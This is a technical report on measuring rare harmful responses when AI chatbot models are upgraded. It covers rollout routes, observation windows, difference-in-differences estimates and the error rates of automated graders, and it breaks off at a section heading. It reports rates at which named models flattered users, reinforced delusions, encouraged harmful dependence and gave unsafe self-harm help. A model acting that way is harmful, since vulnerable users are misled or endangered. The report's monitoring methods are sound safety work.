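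In a 2024 experiment, one group used a chatbot for social and emotional purposes for at least 10 minutes a day over five weeks, while another group carried on as usual. The first group became more attached to the AI, but neither group reported a measurable rise in dependence. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, surveyed 114 of the original 149 participants a year later and found no detectable difference between the groups in dependence or problematic use. With so few people, the survey could have missed a moderate effect. It may also have lost some of the people most at risk, because 74 percent of the 35 people who did not take part had reported a mental health condition, compared with 47 percent of those who did.

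The trials support the idea that some effects on users grow over weeks, but most tested what happens when people start talking to a chatbot regularly. In an upgrade test, both groups may have used the old version for years, and only the extra reliance caused by the new one counts. Kirk and colleagues come closest to an upgrade test because they randomly assigned people to different variants of a model, but most of their outcomes, including reliance, are survey answers. A company that counts harm events in its logs would miss reliance unless its definition of harm covered conversations that encourage it.

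The test in the running example lasts 14 days, so both windows also miss any harm that takes four weeks to develop. The average user contributes 7.5 days to the open window, and only those who upgrade on day 1 contribute the full 14.

### A small bias or two different questions

Microsoft's researchers define a single true effect, the average over a normal week, and treat any departure from it as bias, which they accept because it is small. Ankargren and colleagues argue that each window correctly estimates a different quantity, and that the analyst has to decide which one the company needs.

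Microsoft and Spotify's researchers disagree partly because they use different metrics. Microsoft's double average divides by active days, so a constant daily effect gives the same result under both windows. Spotify's researchers study totals, which grow with time even when the daily effect is constant. In the running example, a constant effect adds up to 7.5 days' worth of harm under an open window and 7 under a bounded one, but if the test runs for 28 days, the totals are 14.5 and 7.

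The rest comes from the two studies' assumptions about what makes an effect change. Microsoft's worked cases let it vary with the calendar, and Spotify's let it vary with time since exposure. A real model's effect could vary with both, but neither study analyses that combination. Spotify's guidance doesn't keep strictly to one view. *What is an Estimand?* explains that each estimand answers a different question, while *Experimentation RFP*, a guide for buyers, warns that unequal observation times "can bias estimates".

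For harms, the more useful view is that the two windows measure different quantities. A bounded window measures how much harm the new model does in a person's first week, a definite quantity that a company can compare across releases. An open window measures harm averaged over whatever mixture of new and experienced users the rollout happened to produce, which nobody would choose to measure for its own sake. That average is acceptable for an alarm, which only has to detect that something has become worse, but it is a poor basis for telling the public or a regulator how harmful a model is. Neither window measures the long-run rate once people have settled into using the model, which probably matters most for a version that stays in service for months.

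An analyst can check whether the effect is changing before relying on either number. For users who all start on the same day, Sadeghi and colleagues subtract the control group's change between two periods from the treatment group's change:

(T₂ − T₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

T and C are the results for the treatment and control groups, and the subscripts mark the earlier and later periods. Suppose the groups are the same size, the treatment group has 6 harm events in its first week and 12 in its second, and the control group has 4 in each. The estimated increase in the effect is 6 events. But if the events are independent, the standard error of that estimate is about 5, so chance could easily produce the whole increase.

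## Do people move to a new AI model all at once or at different times?

Whether people move all at once depends on how the new version reaches them. When a company changes the default model on its own servers, it can move everyone to the new version within a day or two. When a model arrives with a phone update, people move to it over many months, often on dates they choose. Those choices matter because people who upgrade early may face a different risk of harm from those who upgrade late. Ankargren and colleagues assume that the two groups are alike, which is doubtful for several of the ways people get a new AI model.

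### Routes to a new version

Everyone in a fixed target population can encounter a change as soon as the company deploys it, while an evolving target population grows as people upgrade. The table shows which type of population matches each of the main ways people move to a new AI model.

| Route | Who sets the upgrade date | Closest population model |
|---|---|---|
| Default model in a hosted chatbot | The company | Fixed, within each subscription plan |
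| Model picker | Each user | Evolving, and users can switch back |
| API with a "latest model" name | The company | Fixed |
| API with a pinned version | Each developer, up to the retirement date | Evolving, with a deadline |
| Enterprise opt-in | A workspace owner | Evolving, one workplace at a time |
| App that needs an update | Each user | Evolving |
| Model on the device | Mostly each user, by updating or restarting | Evolving |

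According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, when GPT-6 reached ChatGPT in October 2026, paying users got GPT-6 Sol and users of the Free and Go plans got GPT-6 Luna. ChatGPT therefore had two fixed populations. Users within each population still start being observed on different days, because someone who opens the chatbot once a week may not see the new model until day 6.

A company can also stagger the upgrade itself. Under GitLab's *Code Suggestions Model Rollout Guide*, staff get a new coding assistant model first, followed by all users, preferably a percentage at a time. If the company draws each percentage at random, upgrade times vary without users choosing them, so early and late users would be alike. Late cohorts would still have incomplete weeks, so Microsoft's weekend bias could arise. GitLab can also exempt customers who aren't ready to switch, and they are not a random sample.

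Users can choose their model when an app has a model picker. OpenAI's Codex desktop app, a coding tool, keeps whichever model a person selected manually. Paying ChatGPT users have also been able to keep some older models for a while. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company announced in May 2026 that GPT-4.5 would remain available for another 30 days and the o3 model for another 90.

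Developers who reach a model through an API, an interface that lets one program call another, often name an exact version. According to *Model deprecations*, Anthropic gives them at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released version, and requests to that version then fail. Claude Opus 4.5 got 60 days, from 23 November 2026 to 22 January 2027. OpenAI normally gives at least six months for generally available models, but may give only about two weeks for previews. Developers can instead call "chat-latest". When OpenAI pointed that name to the newest ChatGPT model on 7 October 2026, all the developers using it moved at once.

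Customers of Microsoft's cloud service can set their software to move when a new default version appears, move when the current version expires, or never move automatically, in which case it stops working when the model is retired. One developer's decision moves everyone who uses the app, so a thousand upgraded users may represent only a few independent decisions.

Office workers may have to wait for an administrator to enable a new model. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*, OpenAI left GPT-6 Astra off by default for eligible enterprise and university customers, and a workspace owner can enable it for everyone or for particular roles. Programmers also can't use Astra in Codex's command-line program until they update to a recent version. The people using a model can therefore differ by how they access it, so an analyst should randomly assign users within each access route rather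 than compare routes.

Models that run on a device probably spread most slowly. According to Apple's *Foundation Models updates*, the model on an iPhone changes when its owner installs a system update such as iOS 26.4 or iOS 27. MacRumors' *Apple Reveals How Many iPhones Were Running iOS 26 Before WWDC* (2026) gives Apple's adoption figures for 7 June 2026, almost nine months after iOS 26 came out. By then, 79 percent of all iPhones ran it, compared with 86 percent of those introduced in the previous four years. AppleInsider reported that the overall figure was 66 percent on 12 February. At that pace, fewer than 2 percent of iPhones would have upgraded during a two-week test in the spring, all of them late upgraders. The figures are only a rough guide, since they include phones too old to run Apple's model.

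The company can influence who upgrades first. Apple released iOS 27 on 14 September 2026 but listed it under "Also Available" for people on iOS 26 until 8 October, according to MacRumors. Many of those who installed it in the first three weeks probably sought it out.

The Chrome browser runs a model on the user's computer. Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025) describes how Chrome checks for a new model when the browser starts, downloads it in the background and swaps it in immediately. Someone who leaves the browser open for weeks will upgrade later than someone who restarts it every morning. Chrome also chooses a larger or smaller model based on the computer's graphics hardware, so people with weaker machines may get a less capable model.

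### Why upgraders and non-upgraders make a poor comparison

In Microsoft's Edge tests, everyone in the comparison has upgraded and is randomly assigned to a group, so the groups differ only by chance and by the feature under test. Without random assignment, a comparison between people who have the new model and people who still have the old one may also reflect other differences between the groups.

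Suppose the two models are equally harmful, but people who upgrade in the first week have 1 harm event per 1,000 user-days and people who upgrade in the second week have 3. At the end of day 7, the upgraded group has a rate of 1 and the group still waiting has a rate of 3. The new model appears to prevent two-thirds of harm although it has prevented none, and a larger sample would make this false result look more certain.

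Comparisons of early and late upgraders can be confounded, because some trait of the users may affect both when they upgrade and how often they come to harm. In the iPhone figures, owners of newer phones upgrade sooner, and they may well differ in income and in how they use AI. Attachment to a model is a stronger example. SlashGear's *4 Big Changes Coming To ChatGPT In 2026* reports that OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, then restored it after some paying subscribers said they preferred its warmth. Comparing people who stayed on GPT-4o with people who moved to GPT-5 would mix the effect of the model with the effect of being attached to a chatbot.

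App developers who use Apple's model can't avoid this problem by randomly assigning users to models, because the system update replaces the old model. Apple's *Updating prompts for new model versions* advises developers to record the old model's output before the update, because Apple includes the older model only in its beta program. Developers can test different prompts on updated phones, but not different models. A browser maker has more control, because it could let a random half of browsers fetch the new model when they check for an update and hold the others back for two weeks. People would still choose when to restart, but that choice would affect both groups equally.

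### Intention-to-treat analysis

If a company can't randomly assign the upgrade, it can randomly assign an offer, for example by showing an update reminder to half of its users. An *intention-to-treat analysis* then compares everyone who got the reminder with everyone who didn't, regardless of who upgraded. Random assignment makes the two groups alike, so eager upgraders don't distort the result.

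Comparing the two groups dilutes the new model's effect, because they differ only partly in how much they use it. Suppose the new model adds 2 harm events per 1,000 user-days. People use it on 50 percent of user-days in the reminded group and on 10 percent in the other group, where some upgrade unprompted. The difference in harm between the groups is 40 percent of 2, or 0.8 events per 1,000 user-days. Under the sample-size rule given earlier, detecting an effect 40 percent as large takes 1/0.4², or about six times, as many users.

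Dividing 0.8 by 0.4 recovers the original 2, provided that the reminder affects harm only by causing upgrades and never discourages anyone from upgrading. But this estimate applies only to people who upgraded because of the reminder, not to those who would have ignored it, who may be the people the change could harm most.

Intention-to-treat analysis doesn't make up for a lack of random assignment. Microsoft, for example, upgrades customers automatically, region by region, when a model retires. Customers don't choose their region's date, which removes some self-selection, but users in Japan and Brazil differ in language, law and habits. Comparing them by scheduled upgrade date would still mix the effects of the region with those of the model.

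### Staggered difference-in-differences

Without random assignment, an analyst can compare changes instead of levels. Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna developed a widely used method in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (2021). For each cohort g and each later day t, their method estimates an effect. In its simplest form:

Effect(g, t) = [Y_g(t) − Y_g(g − 1)] − [Y_c(t) − Y_c(g − 1)]

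Here Y_g is the average outcome in the cohort that upgraded on day g, Y_c is the average among people who have not upgraded by day t, and g − 1 is the day before the upgrade. Suppose the early upgraders' harm rate rises from 1 to 2 per 1,000 user-days after they get the new model, while the rate among people who have not upgraded stays at 3. Subtracting each group's earlier rate removes the permanent difference between the groups, so the estimate is (2 − 1) − (3 − 3), or 1 extra event per 1,000 user-days.

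Estimating the effect separately for each cohort avoids an error in simpler regressions, which partly use people who have already upgraded as a comparison group. If the upgrade's effect on those people is still growing, the regression subtracts that growth as though it were a background trend, and in bad cases the estimate has the wrong sign.

The method assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that without the upgrade, both groups' outcomes would have changed by the same amount. This is hard to defend when the groups start from very different harm rates. For example, if an alarming news story doubled everyone's rate under either model, from 1 to 2 among upgraders and from 3 to 6 among those still waiting, the formula would give (2 − 1) − (6 − 3), or −2. A model with no effect would appear to prevent more harm than the upgraders originally suffered. Comparing ratios would give the right answer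 here because both rates doubled, but it would give a wrong one if the story had raised both rates by the same amount.

Trends also diverge when people upgrade because of something that has just happened to them. A person who installs an update after a run of bad answers would probably have had fewer bad answers the following week anyway. Analysts usually check whether the groups followed parallel trends before the upgrade, but a handful of harm events is too few to rule out most differences. The estimate is also noisy because it combines four averages rather than two, which roughly doubles the variance if the periods are equally long and the counts are independent.

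The method doesn't work for some rollouts. If a company switches a hosted default for everyone within two days, there is no comparison group by the third day. The standard version also assumes that people who upgrade stay upgraded, but people with a model picker can switch back.

Callaway and Sant'Anna also address a problem that affects the choice of window. To see how an effect develops after an upgrade, an analyst averages the cohorts' results by days since upgrading. Only the early cohorts have reached the later days, so an apparent change over time may just reflect a change in which cohorts are in the average. One of their remedies is to keep only cohorts with data for the full span, as a bounded window does.

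### Who drops out of a bounded window

Random assignment among upgraders prevents confounding between the groups, but it doesn't determine which upgraders the analysis covers. In the running example, the bounded window excludes everyone who upgrades on days 8 to 14. Suppose their harm rate is 3r, where r is the rate among people who upgrade on days 1 to 7.

| Quantity | Calculation | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
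| Average over all users | (7 × r + 7 × 3r) / 14 | 2r |
| Open window, pooled rate | (77 × r + 28 × 3r) / 105 | 1.53r |
| Cumulative windowed analysis, pooled rate | (49 × r + 28 × 3r) / 77 | 1.73r |
| Bounded window, pooled rate | (49 × r) / 49 | r |

The bounded window correctly measures the early upgraders but contains no information about the late upgraders. Its result is half the average rate across users, and a larger test with the same schedule would not change that. The open window's pooled rate is also too low, because late upgraders are half of all users but supply only 28 of every 105 user-days. A double average over the open window, which counts every user equally, would give 2r but rely heavily on people with only a day or two of data.

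How much this matters for comparing two models depends on whom the new model harms. Suppose some users have a harm rate of r under the old version and others have a rate of 3r. If the new version raises everyone's rate by half, both windows correctly show harm at 1.5 times the old level. But the measured increase is 0.5r with the bounded window and 0.77r with the open one, while the average user's rate rises by r. A company could ignore this difference if it cares only about the ratio, but not if it wants to predict how many people the release will hurt.

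The result is worse if the new version doubles the rate among late upgraders but doesn't change it among early ones. The average user's rate then rises by 1.5r, but the open window shows an increase of 0.8r and the bounded window shows none, no matter how many people take part.

The factor of three is only an illustration. No published study appears to have compared harm rates between early and late upgraders to an AI model, and early upgraders could have the higher rate if enthusiasts use the model for riskier tasks. A company can investigate this by comparing early and late cohorts in its own control group over the same number of days since entry. Control users keep the old version throughout, so a difference in harm between these cohorts comes from the people or the dates rather than the new model. Logs from before the upgrade would let the company compare the cohorts over the same dates.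 They also cover people who never upgrade during the test, whom both windows leave out.

### When a new model changes how much people use it

Mahmoudzadeh and colleagues consider it a mild assumption that a new version leaves people's active days unchanged. This assumption is less safe for chatbots, because an update may change the style of conversation. In March 2026, for example, OpenAI adjusted GPT-5.3 Instant to use fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…", which invite the user to send another message. The company published no figures on whether people then chatted less. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people found the relationship-seeking variants more engaging, at least at first, so people could plausibly return to a warmer model more often.

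A change in use can distort the double average even when the number of harm events stays the same. Suppose a woman talks to the old model on two days a week, both times in distress, and receives one harmful answer. Her average is 0.5 per active day. The new model gives her the same harmful answer, but she likes the model enough to come back on two more days for recipes. Her average falls to 0.25, although the harm is the same. If the answer had frightened her away after one day, her average would have risen to 1.

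A rate of harm per conversation can miss an increase in total harm when people use a new model more. If 100,000 people each have 10 conversations a week and 1 in 10,000 conversations leads to harm, the company should expect 100 harm events a week. If a new model is equally safe per conversation but people have 12 conversations a week, it should expect 120. The rate per conversation would stay the same, but the number of harm events per user would rise by 20 percent. The company needs both figures to tell whether harm increased because the model is less safe or because people use it more.

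Analysts should compare active days and conversations per user between the two groups before interpreting any harm rate. They can also count harm events per user over the same number of calendar days since the upgrade, including inactive days as zeros. They should also analyze people who leave for good separately, because the model can't harm them after they leave.

### Switching between versions

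Chatbot users don't always get the version assigned to them, and one person may get answers from several models in an afternoon. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 mini in March 2026, paying users who reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking fell back to the smaller model. Heavy users reach limits most often, so grouping people by the model that answered would bring back confounding. Comparing the groups as assigned is better, even though it makes the measured difference somewhat smaller. If 20 percent of the treatment group's answers come from the old model, and those conversations are no riskier than the rest, a true difference of 2 events per 1,000 user-days shrinks to 1.6.

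Dilution can be far greater when switching depends on the topic. In October 2025, OpenAI said that its router would send sensitive parts of conversations, including signs of acute distress, to GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected GPT-5 Auto or a non-reasoning model. If a test uses a similar router for both groups, the same model may handle the most dangerous conversations in each. The test would find little difference, even if the candidate handled distress badly. That result would be correct for the product as a whole but misleading about the candidate, which could do harm if the company later changed the router. Logs therefore need to record which model wrote each answer.

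People can also move between groups by switching accounts. Since October 2026, OpenAI has let people stay signed in to two ChatGPT accounts on a phone and switch between them. If a test assigns accounts independently and splits them equally, half of the people with two accounts in the test will have one in each group.

Sometimes the company switches everyone back to the previous model. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. Nobody could have used that version for seven days, so a 7-day bounded window would have contained no users.

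### What carries over from the old version

Conversations that began with an old model often continue with the new one. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 in March 2026, existing chats continued automatically on newer models. ChatGPT accounts also have a memory that persists between chats. If the old model encouraged a user's false belief for a month, the new model may start with that history in its context, and both models could have contributed to a harm event on the first day after the switch.

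Random assignment still gives a fair comparison, because both groups begin with similar histories from the old model. But the test measures the new model working from the old model's notes. As the new model adds its own notes, its effect may grow or fade, even if the model itself stays the same. Results from the first week might then not predict the second month well, whichever window the analyst uses.

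Carry-over is harder to handle when people switch back. Someone who tries the new model for three days and then returns to the old one may keep memories that the new model helped create, so the old model's later answers no longer show what it would have done alone. Carry-over can also happen between tests, when people who used last month's candidate model enter this month's test. Drawing new random groups for each test spreads these effects evenly across the groups.

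No published study appears to have measured how much stored memory changes harm rates after an upgrade. A company could measure this by starting a random sample of new conversations without memory on both the old and new models, then checking whether the difference in harm rates between the models changes. But because the harms are rare, splitting the data this way would leave very few events in each part.

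## How rare are harmful outputs, and how well can they be counted?

Some of the most serious kinds of harmful response seem to occur a few times in every 100,000 ChatGPT responses. Better-known statistics describe how many users are in trouble rather than how many responses are harmful. Harmful responses are hard to count because automatic graders can easily make more mistakes than there are harmful responses to find.

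### Risky conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives three pairs of estimates.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs only) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs, including suicidal thoughts) |
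| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve. Some people appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added together.

These are rates of risky conversations, which depend mostly on the users. Someone planning suicide may send the same message to either version of a model, so an upgrade test has to compare the two versions' responses.

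Differences between users can be large. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) found that the rate at which people harass chatbots varied 13-fold across 24 models. Most of that variation was already present in the user's first message, before the model had written anything. Some models attract more hostile users, a kind of confounding that random assignment prevents.

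### Harmful responses

The most detailed published rates come from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI. They sampled about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and used a grader, a language model that labels other models' output, to classify the last response in each. The table gives harmful responses per 100,000.

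| Type of response | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Support for extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |

Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, responses that reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs rose from 3.5 to 5.2 per 100,000, and responses that encouraged harmful dependence rose from 12.6 to 32.1. The GPT-5.4 sample had about 700,000 conversations, so its self-harm rate is based on only about 26 responses.

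The table can't show which version is safest, because each version ran on different dates. For the typical category, Williams and colleagues found that rates varied more from week to week within a version than between successive versions. Changes to OpenAI's instructions to its models may explain some of the weekly variation. The sample also covers only the "Thinking" versions and leaves out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files.

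*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is Anthropic's closest equivalent, a study of 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. About 1 conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user. Claude's responses had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion, in 0.076 percent of conversations. The study also looked for signs that harm had followed, such as a user acting on a false belief, and found distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations. These rates can't be ranked against OpenAI's because the definitions differ and Anthropic counted conversations, while OpenAI counted responses.

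Sharma and colleagues also found that distortion usually grew as a conversation went on, so the model's own replies may affect which conversations become risky. An analyst who counts harmful responses only within risky conversations can therefore miss an increase in harm. Suppose 100 conversations become risky under the old version, which responds badly in 10 of them. Under the new version, 200 become risky and 15 get a bad response. The failure rate within risky conversations falls from 10 to 7.5 percent, but the number of bad responses rises by half. To avoid this error, the denominator needs to include everyone in the group, or at least depend only on what users wrote before the model replied.

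Milder faults are far more common. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude was sycophantic in 9 percent of conversations where people sought personal guidance, and in 25 percent of those about relationships. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance. The rate of such a common fault is much easier to compare between versions, but it's a useful warning sign only if it rises and falls with the rates of more serious harms.

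Stress tests also produce high rates because researchers choose prompts to provoke failures. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), GPT-5 responded harmfully to 12 percent of self-harm and suicide prompts, and GPT-5.1 to 44 percent. In the ChatGPT sample, the self-harm rate barely differed between the Thinking versions of those models. The two studies may have tested different variants and used different definitions of harm, but a large change on hard prompts need not appear in ordinary use.

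OpenAI measures harmful responses in A/B tests. Its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that the harms were so rare and the tests so small that the results had wide error bars. The addendum describes six comparisons, covering two models and three types of harm. Only one, which found that GPT-5.1 Thinking encouraged emotional reliance less often than its predecessor, had high statistical confidence.

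OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on the August update, describes a rise from 3.3 to 9.9 percent in the share of responses that broke policy in simulated conversations about self-harm. OpenAI saw no increase in its online experiments. The update may have been no worse in ordinary use, or the experiments may have been too small to detect the change. The report doesn't give the number of events, which would help distinguish these explanations.

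Almost all of these figures come from the companies themselves. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes Steven Adler, a former leader of safety projects at OpenAI, warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them.

### Messages, conversations, users and user-days

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs of Mental Health Challenges* converts OpenAI's percentages into counts. Each week, possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in about 560,000 of 800 million users (0.07%) and 1.8 million of 18 billion messages (0.01%). The share of users is seven times the share of messages because most of an affected person's messages are about other things.

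Harmful responses behave the same way. Suppose 10,000 users receive 400,000 responses in a week, and 12 are harmful. Those 12 occur in 6 conversations with 4 people.

| Unit | Number affected | Total | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | 12 | 400,000 | 3 |
| Conversation | 6 | 80,000 | 7.5 |
| User-day | 5 | 70,000 | 7.1 |
| User, over the week | 4 | 10,000 | 40 |

A new version can change one of these rates without changing the others. If it splits its answers into twice as many short responses and 12 are still harmful, the rate per response halves to 1.5, although there is no less harm.

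The rate per user avoids that problem, but it depends on how long users are observed. If 0.15 percent of users show suicidal intent each week, the share over two weeks could be anything from 0.15 percent, if the same people return, to 0.30 percent, if they are all different. Totals over longer periods can also count a case more than once. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), which estimates monthly totals from OpenAI's weekly figures, notes that this may happen when a conversation lasts more than a week.

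The user-day is the most convenient unit for comparing windows. The average ChatGPT user sent about 22 messages a week in OpenAI's 2025 figures. If people who used GPT-5.4 Thinking sent messages at the same rate, 3.7 unsafe self-harm responses per 100,000 equals roughly 1 per 10,000 user-days.

### How a good grader can hide a doubling

A grader's *sensitivity* is the share of harmful conversations that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless ones that it does not flag. Suppose the old version causes harm in 1 conversation in 10,000 and the new version in 2. The grader has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 99.9 percent, and each group has a million conversations.

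| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 100 | 200 |
| Harmful and flagged | 90 | 180 |
| Harmless but flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total flagged | 1,090 | 1,180 |
| Flagged rate | 0.109% | 0.118% |

The harm has doubled, but the flagged rate rises by only 8 percent. With perfect sensitivity, it would still rise by only 9 percent. Raising specificity to 99.99 percent would remove nine-tenths of the false alarms, and the same doubling would then raise the flagged rate by 47 percent.

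Published error bars often don't account for false alarms. For distorted beliefs, Sharma and colleagues give a range of 0.045 to 0.052 percent, which is about the width that chance alone would produce with 720 events. If their whole procedure wrongly flagged 1 harmless conversation in 2,000, false alarms could account for all 720. They checked their grader against human labels, and over 95 percent of its ratings were within one step of the human rating on a four-step scale. That agreement is good, but it doesn't establish a specificity of 99.95 percent. They consider their estimate a likely lower bound because many people never report back on what they did, but false alarms would make the estimate too high.

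### Correcting the count

If the analyst knows the grader's error rates, she can work backwards to the true rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the standard formula, the *Rogan-Gladen correction*, from the two sources of flags. If θ is the true rate and p is the flagged rate, then:

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives:

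θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the old version, the corrected rate is (0.00109 − 0.001) / 0.899, or 1 in 10,000. The correction removes the bias but not the noise from the false alarms. The variance of the corrected rate is p(1 − p)/(nJ²), where p is the flagged rate before correction, n is the number of conversations, and J is the denominator above. Here, that is about 13 times the variance with a perfect grader.

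Estimating the grader's specificity is the bigger difficulty. Among 10,000 harmless conversations labelled by people, the grader would wrongly flag about 10, though chance could make it 7 or 13. That uncertainty adds a standard error of 3.5 per 10,000 to an estimate of 1 per 10,000. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends choosing the mix of harmful and harmless labelled examples that gives the narrowest confidence interval. For rare harms, that means labelling mostly harmless conversations.

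Sometimes the correction can't be used. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets its corrected estimate to zero whenever the flagged rate is below the false-alarm rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader that caught only about a fifth of the problem patterns in a live system and flagged nothing in one batch, so no formula could recover the rate for that batch.

Human review is usually a better use of the labels. Reviewers read all 1,090 flagged conversations from the old version and confirm the 90 harmful ones. They also read a random 10,000 of the rest to estimate how many the grader missed. Each harmful conversation they find in that sample adds about 100 to the estimate, so it is right on average but imprecise. Usually they will find none, which is only weak evidence that the grader missed few. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*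 (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) notes that a sample of 100,000 has a 95 percent chance of containing at least one event when the true rate is 3 per 100,000. For a sample of 10,000 to have the same chance, the rate must be 3 per 10,000.

Reviewers can get a better estimate by reading more of the conversations that the grader nearly flagged. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Manickavasagam, 2026) describes a content-safety system that similarly samples risky and widely seen items more often. It keeps the estimate unbiased by weighting each item to offset its chance of selection. The system has run daily for more than a year, although a language model does the labelling and people check it against a reference set.

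*Prediction-powered inference* instead starts with the harm rate in a random sample labelled by people, then adjusts it according to whether the grader flags a larger share of the full data than of that sample. The PPI++ version chooses the size of the adjustment to minimize the variance of the estimate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a related method, which estimates how often people call a conversation harmful at each grader score, averages those estimates over all the data, and corrects the average with the human labels.

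The table compares the methods for the old version, assuming a million conversations, a true rate of 1 per 10,000 and reviewers who never make mistakes. The row with near misses also assumes that 9 of the 10 missed cases are among the 10,000 conversations that came closest to being flagged.

| Method | Human labels | Standard error, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect grader | 0 | 0.10 |
| Rogan-Gladen, error rates known exactly | 0 | 0.37 |
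| Rogan-Gladen, specificity estimated from labels | 10,000 | 3.5 |
| PPI++ with a random sample | 10,000 | 0.96 |
| Review of all flagged and 10,000 others | 11,090 | 0.33 |
| Review of all flagged, 5,000 near misses and 5,000 others | 11,090 | 0.17 |

PPI++ does barely better here than ignoring the grader, which would give 1.0, because more than nine in ten flags are false. It works much better when the grader makes few errors relative to the rate of harm. The last two methods do well because they use human labels where most of the harmful conversations are.

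### When the grader errs differently on the two versions

Comparing versions could avoid the specificity problem if the grader makes errors at the same rates on both. The unknown false-alarm rate would then cancel out, and the difference in harm rates would equal the difference in flagged rates divided by J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). One set of human labels would serve both versions.

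This shortcut is dangerous for rare harms. Suppose the new version is exactly as harmful as the old one, but its warmer style lowers the grader's specificity from 99.90 to 99.89 percent. The flagged rate rises to 0.119 percent, which the correction converts to an estimate of 2.1 harmful conversations per 10,000, so harm appears to have doubled.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found large differences of this kind when language models graded biology answers. For one grader, J was 0.09 on answers from one model and 0.38 on answers from another. Correcting the results with the same error rates for both models gave high confidence in the wrong one. Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and reporting the difference. That check is necessary but too coarse for rare harms, because no affordable set of labels would reveal a change of 0.01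 percentage points in specificity. People can remove the false alarms directly by reviewing the flagged conversations from both groups without knowing which version wrote them.

A grader may also favour models from its own company. Sheahan and Carroll raised this concern about their ranking of 15 models, so they repeated the ranking with a second grader. Only 5 of the 105 pairs of models changed order. However, both graders were OpenAI models, so the check could have missed a preference they shared.

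Human reviewers make errors too. In OpenAI's 2025 study, clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71 to 77 percent of the time. If there is a right answer and two clinicians err independently and equally often, each would be right about 82 to 87 percent of the time. The responses concerned serious mental health situations, so agreement on ordinary conversations is probably much higher. But even a small error rate matters in the random sample of unflagged conversations. If reviewers wrongly call 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations harmful, they will count 10 false cases in a sample of 10,000. Each sampled conversation represents about 100, so these errors add about 1,000 to the estimated number of harmful conversations, ten times the true number.

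Sending every apparent case in that sample to two more reviewers would remove most of these errors, and it adds little work because there are so few cases. It won't settle cases where clinicians disagree about what counts as harm, so the company has to set a rule for those before the test, such as counting a response as harmful when at least two of three clinicians say so, and apply it to both versions.

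## How much information does a bounded window lose when harms are rare?

In the running example, a bounded window discards 53 percent of the information about a rare harm whose risk stays constant after the upgrade. This is much larger than the loss Microsoft calculated for double averages. The loss shrinks, and can become a gain, if the harm fades soon after people upgrade. It also shrinks if the same few users suffer most of the harm.

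### The Poisson model

When a harm is rare, each user-day has a tiny chance of producing a harm event, and a test contains a great many user-days. The *Poisson distribution* describes how many events to expect in such cases. If the true rate is λ events per user-day and a group has t user-days, the chance of exactly n events is:

P(n) = e^(−λt) (λt)ⁿ / n!

The mean and variance of the count are both λt. *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates* (Pandey, Dang and colleagues, 2020) uses this model at Microsoft to check whether a new feature makes rented cloud machines fail more often. It estimates the failure rate as the pooled rate, n/t, whose variance is λ/t.

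The standard error, as a share of the rate, is 1/√(λt), so precision depends only on the expected number of events, λt. A group that expects 100 events can measure its rate to within about 10 percent. A group that expects 4 can measure it to within about 50 percent, whether those events come from 4,000 user-days or 4 million.

The model assumes that one event doesn't make another more likely, but it allows the risk to vary from day to day. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek, 2022) treats errors in newly released software as Poisson events whose rate rises and falls with traffic. If a busy weekend multiplies the rate in both groups by the same factor, the chance that the next event comes from the treatment group stays the same. With groups of equal size, that chance is 1/2 if the two versions are equally harmful and 2/3 if the new version doubles the rate.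 An analyst can therefore compare the groups using the counts alone.

### Why the loss is larger than 23 percent

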